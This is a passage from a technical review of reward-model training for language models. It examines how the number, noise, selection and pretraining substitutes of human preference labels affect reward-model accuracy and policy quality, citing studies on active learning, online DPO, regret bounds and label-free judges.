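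This experiment also gives evidence about the 2,000-comparison threshold, because it starts well below 2,000 and uses much newer starting models. The ten reward models in each fit were evenly spaced along √log M, so about three of them used 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the gold score had stayed flat up to 2,000 comparisons and then risen along a straight line, √log M would have explained only about 96% of the variation. It explained 99.2% for the smallest reward model, which suggests that this model was already improving between 600 and 2,000 comparisons. With noisy labels it explained 95.1%, so the score could have been flat at first.

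Two features of the design make it hard to say how much 600 labels can do. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the reward model with 600 comparisons took one training step, while the one with 300,000 took 500. Repeating the small datasets, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did, would have separated the effect of more labels from the effect of more training. The first 600 comparisons also came from only two prompts. The reward model might have learned more about judging responses to new prompts if those comparisons had covered 600 prompts.

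### How noise affects the curve

In the noisy version, Bradley-Terry randomness reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, and the gold score still grew with √log M. The fit loosened somewhat, from 99.2% to 95.1% for the smallest reward model and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the middle one. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. They plot the clean and noisy curves but don't quantify the reward lost.

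We can use the law to estimate roughly how much label noise matters. Uniform flips at a rate of 33.6% multiply the labels needed on near-ties by about nine. If we assume that noise has the same effect as dividing M by nine, then with p = 1 it lowers √log M by 9% at 300,000 comparisons and by 14% at 6,000. With p = 1%, the loss at 300,000 comparisons is about 15%. The true losses are probably smaller, because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on pairs where the choice matters little.

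The slow growth in accuracy helps explain why policies tolerate so much random noise. If the last 90% of a large dataset adds little, noise that destroys 90% of the information does little damage. The same noise does more damage when labels are scarce, because each label adds more accuracy in a small dataset. This reasoning doesn't apply to systematic errors, which don't act like a reduction in the number of labels.

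### What ten times as many labels buy

The value of a tenfold increase in labels depends on the size of the dataset and on p. The table shows how much √log(pM) rises, assuming that labels rather than the KL budget limit the policy.

| Increase in comparisons | Extra improvement if p = 1 | Extra improvement if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 15% | 41% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 12% | 22% |
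| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10% | 15% |

The developer also has to optimize harder to use the extra labels fully. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log M by 2.3, and raising the KL divergence of best-of-N by 2.3 takes about ten times as many samples, so N should grow roughly in proportion to M.

OpenAI's summarization results lead to a similar estimate. Each doubling of the labels adds 1.1 points of measured accuracy, so a tenfold increase adds 3.7 points, or about 5.5 points of true accuracy if 17% of the test labels are wrong. Suppose this raises the reward model's true accuracy from 75% to 80.5%. By Wen and colleagues' formula for independent errors, the improvement from best-of-N would then be 16% larger, rising from 71% to 82% of what a perfect reward model would give.

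Both estimates assume that the new comparisons resemble the old ones. A developer may do better than these estimates by choosing comparisons deliberately or by starting with a reward model already trained on other preference data.

### Published training programmes

Developers have built successful reward models with very different numbers of labels. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and combined them with 1.5 million from public datasets. Accuracy was still rising when collection stopped, and larger reward models were more accurate with the same amount of data.

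That curve doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. Each week's pairs came from newer versions of the policy, because Meta had found that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy's responses change. The test set drew on every batch, so a reward model trained through a later week was trained on more responses like those in the test set, as well as more responses overall. Comparing a small and a large sample drawn from the same mixture of weeks would isolate the effect of quantity.

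Meta's accuracy figures are also hard to compare with others'. Its helpfulness reward model matched the labels on 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness test, despite the million-odd comparisons, but on 72.0% of Anthropic's. The reward model matched 80.7% of labels when Meta's raters had called one response "significantly better", and 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A reward model can therefore score low on average because the test contains many close pairs, as it will when both responses come from good models.

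HelpSteer2-Preference is at the other extreme, with 6,766 training pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used them to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024. However, the dataset took something like 30,000 to 50,000 human judgements, because there were roughly 10,000 pairs before filtering and most of them had three to five raters.

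The same Llama model already scored 84.0 on the test as a judge before any of this training. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the 6,766 pairs produced a reward model that scored 91.5, about 7.5 points higher. Getting to 94.1 also required HelpSteer2's separate helpfulness ratings, a loss that gives strong preferences more weight, and a final adjustment to the model. A weaker starting model might have needed many more pairs.

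*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a reward model on each of nearly all the popular open preference datasets, and another on all of them combined. None did as well as a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture, and the paper concludes that adding more pairs is not enough to scale preference data. The result fits the evidence from Shen and colleagues, but the comparison didn't hold the number of pairs constant, so it can't separate the benefit of curation from that of size.

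These records show how many labels each developer used, which may be far more than the project needed. Meta might have done nearly as well with 300,000 comparisons, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues with 3,000. Projects that failed because they collected too few labels are also less likely to be published. As an easy remedy, Shen and colleagues propose that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the full set than on 10% to 25% of it.

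## Choosing which comparisons to label

Some labels help much more than others, so a developer may gain more by choosing which pairs to label than by paying for more labels. Researchers call this active learning. In two Google DeepMind experiments, active learning needed about a tenth as many labels as standard training, although part of the saving in one experiment came from collecting labels during training. In other trials, choosing pairs at random worked as well or better. All of these comparisons between chosen and random pairs used labels from scripts or models, so they leave out the mistakes people make on hard pairs.

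### Teaching a simulated robot

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons of short video clips, collected in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. To choose the pairs, they trained three reward models, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. In tests with scripted labels, this rule gave worse results than random choice on some tasks.

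The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. Reward models trained only on comparisons collected at the start of training did poorly, because the policy later reached situations that those comparisons didn't cover. In the video game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, taught the same kind of robot a backflip with 50 human comparisons, and taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Most of the reduction in labels seems to have come from two changes unrelated to how they chose pairs. The robot first explored without labels, rewarded for reaching unfamiliar positions, so even the earliest clips showed varied behavior. The method also rescored all the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changed, so the policy could keep learning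 from it.

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs with random choice, again using scripted labels. One picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and the other picked pairs for which the predicted probability of either option being preferred was closest to 50%. Both helped the four-legged robot learn to walk, but neither helped on two simpler tasks.

### Sixteen responses and 100 reward heads

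Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, brought both ideas to language models by collecting labels throughout training and choosing pairs by disagreement. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and they had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Training repeated these steps:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
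2. For every pair, 100 small networks, called reward heads, each predict the chance that one response beats the other.
3. The algorithm finds the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most and requests a label for it.
4. The 64 new labels update the main reward model and then each head separately.
5. The main reward model's scores update the policy, which writes the responses for the next batch.

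All the heads take the same internal representation of a response as input, so together they add less than 5% to the model's size. Each head combines a network trained on the labels with a fixed random network. The heads' predictions converge where there are many labels, because the trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones, but the random networks keep the predictions apart where there are few.

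The policy update makes a response more likely if the reward model gives it more than a 50% chance of beating the other response in the pair, and less likely otherwise. Earlier methods of this kind improved at first and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the signal for every response.

### Ignorance and true coin tosses

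A reward model may predict 50% because raters really are split, or because it doesn't yet know what they prefer. Another label is useful only in the latter case. A single prediction can't distinguish the two, but the variance between heads can. Suppose the heads make these predictions about two pairs:

| Pair | Half of the heads | Other half | Average | Variance | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
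| Known toss-up | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Unknown preference | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

For the toss-up, every head gives each response a 50% chance, so the rater's answer can't favor one head over another. For the other pair, half of the heads give one response a 90% chance. If the rater picks that response, the odds that those heads are right rise from even to nine to one.

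The variance of the label itself, counted as 0 or 1, is 0.25 for both pairs, because the average prediction is 50% for both. It has two parts:

variance of the label = average of p(1 − p) over the heads + variance of p between the heads,

where p is one head's prediction. For the toss-up, this is 0.25 + 0, so all of the uncertainty is randomness that more labels can't remove. For the unknown preference, it is 0.09 + 0.16, and labels can remove the 0.16. A rule that picks predictions near 50% would treat the two pairs as equally good.

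In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet been trained on any labels, so the variance at this stage mostly measures how differently the network represents the two responses. For a reading-comprehension question, both responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same correct answer, one with a bulleted explanation and the other with a quotation from the article. A label on that pair would mainly teach the reward model which style the rater prefers.

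### What the tenfold saving includes

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a standard method trained on 200,000. The experiment also included two methods in between.

| Method | Source of the responses | Pair sent for labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Policy updated every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen |
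| Information-directed | Policy updated every 64 labels | Highest variance among sixteen |

The tenfold saving is the difference between the offline and information-directed methods, so it combines the effects of fresh responses and of choosing pairs. Comparing the online and information-directed methods would isolate the effect of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves but don't state how many labels choosing pairs saved. They report that all three alternatives did much better than the offline method, so online collection must account for a good part of the saving. For example, if online collection alone cut the labels needed fivefold, choosing pairs would only have to halve them again to make the saving tenfold.

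Fresh responses may not fully explain the online method's advantage either. The online method updates its policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, while the offline method uses random pairs. This difference would help the online method even if both methods had the same labels.

A method that needs a tenth as many labels may also improve the policy only slightly. Under the square-root-log law, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons improves the policy by only about 11% if every comparison is relevant, so a modestly better method can replace many labels.

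### The simulated rater and the thousandfold projection

A simulator, rather than people, labelled the comparisons in this experiment. It scored the two responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from human feedback, and drew the winner at random using the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulator evaluated the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would get a high win rate, and new labels would reinforce those quirks instead of correcting them.

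Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. For each method, they fitted the win rate after n labels with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. The constant b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Two such curves imply that the saving itself grows as a power of n. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230.

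The projection also extrapolates far beyond the data. With 200,000 training prompts and one label per prompt, the offline curve would have to hold up to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. A small bend in either curve would greatly change the thousandfold figure, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a result.

Independent researchers can't easily check even the tenfold saving, because the paper relies on an internal set of prompts and says it does not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

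### Asking about the best responses

An earlier Google DeepMind experiment by several of the same authors studied the choice of pairs without changing the policy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only small reward heads on top of it. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 responses, and a rule chose two of them for a simulated rater to compare. The researchers then tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt.

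They compared choosing pairs at random with three other methods. One favored responses with high predicted rewards, without measuring uncertainty. Infomax chose the pair with the highest variance between ten heads, much as in the later experiment. Double Thompson sampling picked a head at random and took the response it scored highest, then drew more heads until one gave a different response the highest score.

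Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the result of 30,000 random comparisons. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. An example with two heads and four responses shows a possible reason:

| Response | Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

The two heads' predictions for C against D are 95% and 5%, a variance of 0.20. For A against B they are 73% and 27%, a variance of 0.05. Infomax therefore selects C and D for labeling, although both heads already rank these as the worst responses and best-of-N would never select either. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B.

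A variance rule still worked in the later experiment, perhaps because the policy kept improving and wrote fewer responses like C and D. The rule also chose among 16 responses instead of 100, so it had fewer chances to pick useless pairs.

A developer who collects labels once and keeps them all may get a smaller reduction in labels than the tenfold one in the 2024 experiment. The reward models in that experiment trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons, so by the time the random method reached 30,000, it had dropped almost 90% of its labels from the training data. Double Thompson sampling reached the same result with roughly 3,000 labels and could still use all of them.

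Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the simulated rater gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Choosing which pairs to label can therefore work with very noisy labels, provided the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

### When random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from actively choosing pairs. The study trained policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, a version of DPO that collects labels on the current policy's responses. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels. The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in the rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities.

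The table shows win rates against the starting policy for the six cases in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels and judged the results.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2 billion | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
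| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random choice won in all six cases, and in 17 of the 27 cases across all the judges. Active choice took 181 seconds per round of labeling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time matters a great deal when a model supplies the labels almost instantly, but less when a person has to read two long answers.

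Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already write responses informative enough for random pairs to suffice. Their selection rule could also explain the result. It favors pairs with a large difference in implied reward, where the policy is already confident about which response is better. If the policy is right, the label changes it little, because at a gap of 3 the DPO loss gives a pair only a tenth of the gradient weight it gives a tie. Choosing such pairs is nearly the opposite of choosing pairs on which predictions vary, so the result doesn't refute the Google DeepMind experiments. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method.

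Their experiments also show that new labels can't fix a policy when the judge providing them is bad. In one harmlessness run, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Yet the policy's win rate with the judge, a safety reward model called Beaver, was above 70%. New comparisons had corrected the reward model in Pong because the rater could see what was going wrong, but here the judge rewarded the failure, so each new round of labels made it worse.

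Active choice seemed to prevent this kind of collapse in some cases. For Gemma with the Beaver judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random choice and didn't change with active choice. But each average covers only three runs, and the wide spread suggests that a single collapsed run caused most of the drop. On the instruction-following task, with a different reward model as judge, Gemma and Qwen3 lost more than nine points on average under both methods.

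### Guarantees from 2025

Theorists measure a method for choosing comparisons by its regret, the total amount by which the policies it uses during training fall short of the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how a sensible-looking rule can fail this test. Suppose response A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. Some earlier algorithms favor responses that might be much better than a reference response, here A. Until they have tried A, both B and C qualify, so the algorithms keep comparing B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays well short of the best for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and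 β is the strength of the KL penalty. If R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is more than 200 million rounds.

Their solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)). Halving the resulting bound on average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds when β is close to zero, and eight times as many when β = 1.

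*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also compares each new policy with the previous one. Its method draws a reward function at random from those that fit the labels so far and trains a policy to maximize it. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, regret grows no faster than about √(d³T), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. Another version collects a batch of candidate pairs and selects those that differ along the features earlier comparisons covered least.

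Li and Yan prove their bound for a fixed list of responses without prompts, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues require the features to be known in advance, so neither result covers a language model that learns its own features. Both also assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which excludes the labeling errors that would most harm an active method.

### When uncertain pairs are hard for people too

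A pair that is hard for a reward model to rank may also be hard for a person. If raters make more mistakes on the pairs an algorithm selects, the selected dataset is noisier than a random one, and the reward model learns less from each label.

If raters' answers sometimes flip on the pair for which half of the heads predict 10% and half predict 90%, the chance of each recorded answer moves toward 50%.

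| Flip rate on this pair | Chance of the recorded answer, by half of the heads | Variance | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% or 90% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 15% | 22% or 78% | 0.08 | 0.24 bits |
| 35% | 38% or 62% | 0.01 | 0.04 bits |

At a flip rate of 35%, a label on this pair gives less information than a label on a pair where the heads predict 30% and 70% and the flip rate is 15%, which gives 0.06 bits. The algorithm would still choose the first pair, because it doesn't know in advance that raters find it hard. After enough labels on similar pairs, the heads' predictions would converge and the algorithm would choose other pairs, but by then it would have used those labels.

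The simulations already include part of this problem. The simulated raters were erratic on close pairs, and choosing which pairs to label still helped. But people also make mistakes when one response is much better, for example when one of two long proofs contains a subtle error. The heads may well disagree about such a pair, and a rater in a hurry may be guessing.

Collecting labels online can also make the pairs harder to judge, because both responses come from the same improving policy. OpenAI's researchers agreed less often on such pairs of summaries. In the robot experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, the crowd's labels became less useful than scripted ones as the policies improved.

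Noise can also distort the selection rule's choices. Coste and colleagues found much higher variance between reward models when the training labels were noisy. Some of the disagreement that the algorithm treats as a sign of too little data may therefore come from heads fitting different wrong labels.

Systematic errors are worse, because choosing pairs so that the reward model needs fewer labels also lets it learn the raters' biases from fewer labels. Suppose again that raters pick the confident wrong answer 60% of the time on a quarter of the pairs and err 6.7% of the time on the rest. If the heads disagree about confidence, the algorithm will select the pairs that involve it more often. If those pairs grow to half of the dataset, the overall error rate rises from 20% to about 33%.

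A developer can measure how much noisier the labels on selected pairs are by choosing some pairs at random and having two people label a sample of both kinds. If raters agree on 73% of the random pairs but only 63% of the selected ones, about 170 pairs of each kind would make the gap twice its standard error. By the agreement formula, those rates imply errors of about 16% and 24.5%, so a label on a selected near-tie would carry a little over half as much information as one on a random near-tie. The selection rule would then have to find pairs at least 1.8 times as informative to make up for the extra noise. The random pairs are also a fair test set, since accuracy on pairs chosen for being uncertain is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

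## Pretraining and prompting as substitutes for labels

Choosing pairs well makes each label more useful, and starting from a model that can already distinguish good answers from bad leaves less to learn from the labels. In one experiment with 5,000 labelled comparisons, first training on unlabelled responses raised accuracy from 56.5% to as much as 74.7%. However, many of the labels these methods seem to save are replaced by labels from a general preference dataset, forum votes, or the starting model's earlier training.

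In the bound from Zhu and colleagues, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of feature weights to be learned. If earlier training leaves 40 weights to learn instead of 4,096, about a hundredth as many labels should be enough.

### Preference pretraining on forum votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage between ordinary language-model training and training on human labels, in which models learned from millions of pairs of better and worse text. The pairs came from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism.

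The extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when they had 500 labelled pairs, far fewer than the 2,000 that Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models needed to beat guessing. It didn't seem to help smaller models. The large models gained less with 5,000 pairs. These results are averages over seven tasks. Only one, comparing summaries, used people's choices between two responses, while the others tested common sense and moral judgement.

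Askell and colleagues got better results from the forum data by discarding some of the ranking information. They trained the model to prefer A tagged as good over A tagged as bad, and B tagged as bad over B tagged as good, instead of training it to prefer A over B. This version was about 5 points more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points more accurate after fine-tuning on 5,000. They suspect that a detailed ranking of forum posts conflicts with the rankings in later tasks, so fine-tuning has to undo part of it.

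Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with WorldPM, the model that learned from 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They fine-tuned it on three preference datasets and compared it with the same language model fine-tuned without the Stack Exchange training. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version, adjusted for length and formatting. The human votes come from Preference Proxy Evaluations and the reasoning questions from RewardBench.

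| Fine-tuning data | Human votes, no forum stage | Human votes, forum stage | Reasoning, no forum stage | Reasoning, forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.9% | 88.0% | 96.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 63.9% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 66.8% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

On reasoning questions, training on 7,000 pairs after the forum stage worked slightly better than training on 800,000 pairs without it. On human votes, the forum stage added only 1.6 points at 7,000 pairs. Doubling the number of labels usually adds about one point, so this gain is roughly what tripling them would add.

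The rows don't show the effect of dataset size alone, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Without the forum stage, a model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted human votes as well as one trained on UltraFeedback, which has 14 times as many pairs. The forum stage also increased the total number of human judgements by millions of votes. Forum users had already cast these votes for their own reasons, so the developer saved money even though training required more human input.

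### Learning from unlabelled responses

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a reward model partly on responses that nobody had compared. The model reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the letter A or B for the better one. Before it learns to do this, it sees only the prompt and learns to write both responses in turn, by minimizing

loss = −log P(first response | prompt) − log P(second response | prompt, first response).

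To predict the second response from the first, the model has to learn how responses to the same prompt tend to differ. This loss doesn't indicate which response is better. The model learns that in a second stage, from labelled comparisons, by predicting the letter of the preferred response.

The table shows accuracy on comparisons of summaries. The middle rows differ only in which 100,000 unlabelled examples the model saw first.

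| Earlier training | Labelled summary comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 56.5% |
| Unlabelled responses, no summaries | 5,000 | 67.4% |
| Unlabelled responses, some summaries | 5,000 | 71.6% |
| Unlabelled summaries only | 5,000 | 74.7% |
| Unlabelled responses, then 400,000 general labels | 3,000 | 75.6% |
| None | 92,000 | 77.8% |

The 5,000-label rows are the best evidence here that unlabelled text can replace labels. Unlabelled summaries closed most of the gap between 5,000 and 92,000 labels, and even unrelated responses closed about half of it. However, the 5,000-label baseline may have been poorly tuned, which would exaggerate the gap. Its accuracy of 56.5% is low for 5,000 comparisons, given that Gooding and Mansoor got a fairly useful reward model for summaries from 2,000, though with a larger network.

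The 3,000-label result, which Wang, Gan and colleagues emphasize as a large reduction in labelling, came from a model that had already trained on 400,000 labelled comparisons from a general dataset. The model therefore used 403,000 labels to come close to what 92,000 achieved. It may also have learned the same task from some of the 400,000 labels, because the general dataset included comparisons of summaries, which the researchers had to filter out for the "no summaries" row.

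A developer can reuse the 400,000 general labels across tasks. If each new task then needs 3,000 labels instead of 92,000, the total, including the general labels, is lower than with separate training from the fifth task onward. The unlabelled stage matters less once labels are plentiful. With all 400,000 general labels, leaving it out lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points.

### Learning to tell policies apart

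*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method for pretraining reward models without human preference labels. For each text opening, POLAR picks two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first writes two continuations and the second writes one. The reward model is given one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learns to score the other above the second model's. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but the preferred continuation is determined by which model wrote it instead of by a rater's choice.

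A model that can recognize an author still needs labels to learn to judge quality. Company staff ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. The finished model scores an answer by how well it matches a good reference answer.

In one of their examples, the reference answer states that "strawberry" contains three r's. An answer identical to the reference scores 0.7, a reworded correct answer −1.3, a correct answer that first counts the letters −6.5, and a short wrong answer −9.5. All the correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the answer that counts the letters scores 7.2 points below the identical answer because of its form, and only 3 points above the wrong answer.

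Dou and colleagues tested which part of the method mattered by training versions with the same labels but without the reference or the pretraining. They measured how often each reward model picked the second-best response over the third-best, then used each one to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion | Policy score, 1.8 billion | Policy score, 7 billion |
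|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels and reference | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Labels, reference and pretraining | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from showing the reward model a good answer. Pretraining added 1.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one. But it improved the policies by two to three points, perhaps because a policy in training produces responses that the labelled data doesn't cover.

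None of this shows that POLAR needs fewer labels, because every version used all 150,000 rankings. Dou and colleagues contrast that number with 40 million labelled samples for a rival, Skywork-Reward, but elsewhere in the paper they say Skywork-Reward was trained on 80,000 pairs. If the smaller figure is right, POLAR used nearly twice as many labelled examples, each containing three comparisons instead of one.

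POLAR also needs a reference answer for every prompt during reinforcement learning. The researchers took 1.25 million reference answers from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models. No rater was involved, but good answers carry much of the same information as labels. Training the policy to imitate the references directly left its score at 56.4, so using them with the reward model improved the policy more than imitation did.

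### Judges that need no new labels

The cheapest alternative to a trained reward model is to ask a capable language model which of two responses is better. The table uses results from Wang, Gan and colleagues to compare such prompted judges on RewardBench with two reward models trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Judge or reward model | New labels | Hard chat questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
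| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 0 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0 | 70.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0 | 74.3% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 400,000 | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| GRAM | 400,000 | 86.9% | 85.1% |

How well a prompted judge works depends on the model behind it. On average, GPT-4 with no new labels did slightly better than GRAM with 400,000, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing on the hard chat questions, many of which pair a good answer with a polished but flawed one.

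The three judges are more than two years old, so these scores underestimate what a developer can get without labels in 2026. Current models are much stronger at mathematics and coding, and probably judge answers in those fields better too. It is less certain that they predict raters' tastes better, because questions of taste have no correct answer to work out.

### From labelled pairs to written criteria

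A prompted judge can use a few labels without further training. A language model reads some labelled pairs and writes rules that would explain the choices. The developer tests each rule on other labelled pairs, drops the rules that predict the labels badly, and puts the rest in the judge's instructions.

Take the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and suppose the rater preferred the 53-word answer to the 356-word one. At least two rules explain the choice:

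- Prefer the shorter answer.
- If the answer depends on someone's taste, say so directly instead of listing every consideration.

Both rules fit the first pair. Suppose that on a second pair, about replacing a bicycle tire, the rater chose long, complete instructions over a short summary. This is evidence against the first rule but not the second, since replacing a tire isn't a matter of taste. With the second rule in its instructions, the judge can apply it to a question about paint colors that no rater has seen.

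*Auto-Rubric* (2025), a method of this kind, reportedly uses only about 70 labelled pairs. A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to pick the right rule from a list of 20 candidates, but not from 5,000. If the right rule matches 75% of the labels and an irrelevant rule matches 50%, the irrelevant rule has about a 1 in 800 chance of doing at least as well as the right one over 70 pairs. Among 5,000 irrelevant candidates, about six would tie with the right rule or beat it.

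Similar rules are harder to separate. If a rival rule matches 70% of the labels and differs from the right rule on a fifth of the pairs, only about 14 of the 70 pairs distinguish them, and the rival ties or wins about a quarter of the time. Seventy pairs are therefore enough to identify a broad preference from a short list, but not to determine how much raters care about brevity compared with completeness. The short list also has to come from a model that can already interpret the rules.

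### Labels hidden in the starting model

That understanding partly comes from earlier human labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues built their reward models on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained on human feedback, although they avoided using it as a policy because Meta had not disclosed the details of that training. For the earlier Llama 2, Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons. Counting only the labels added to such a model omits the human feedback its developer had already used.

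When Wang, Gan and colleagues dropped the labelled stage, the model still ranked responses about as well. The model can't learn which answer people prefer from unlabelled text, so it must have learned this before the experiment, from its general training, Meta's labels or both.

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) offers some evidence from models without that history. Pan trained reward models with 400 million parameters from ModernBERT, a model built to fill in missing words rather than to chat. The reasoning version scored 91.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 90.6% for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. On chat, her model scored 78.8% and the larger one scored 89.7%. Pan suspects that larger models do better on chat because their developers had already trained them on conversations. When she trained her model on conversations first, its chat score rose to 83.9%.

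This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the larger model's size could explain the remaining gap. Her models also take both responses as input at once, while RewardBench normally has reward models score each one separately. A more direct test would give the same few labels to a base model and to its instruction-tuned version. If only the tuned version did well, the earlier human data would explain much of its performance.

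### Test questions the model has seen

A starting model may also have read the test. RM-Bench takes its coding and mathematics prompts from public collections, and a model that remembers the answer to a problem can pick the correct response without being able to judge a new one. If a share c of the test pairs is familiar in this way and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c)a.

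With a = 75% and c = 20%, measured accuracy is 80%. Gaining those extra five points would normally take about five doublings of the training labels, so even modest contamination can make a few-label method appear to save many labels.

The 20-point drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 doesn't measure contamination, because the newer benchmark is also harder. Preference pairs written after the starting model's training ended would test for contamination more cleanly, especially if the few-label and many-label methods started from the same model.

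### When raters want something else

Pretraining helps most when the starting model's idea of quality matches the raters'. When it doesn't, some of the labels go toward undoing what the model already believes. Suppose its preference for detailed answers carries the weight of 100 labels, 80 of them in favor of detail, while 60% of the real raters prefer brief answers. After n real labels, the estimated share who prefer detail is

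(80 + 0.4n) / (100 + n),

which falls below half only after 300 labels. Without the earlier belief, a simple majority of 65 labels would be right about 95% of the time.

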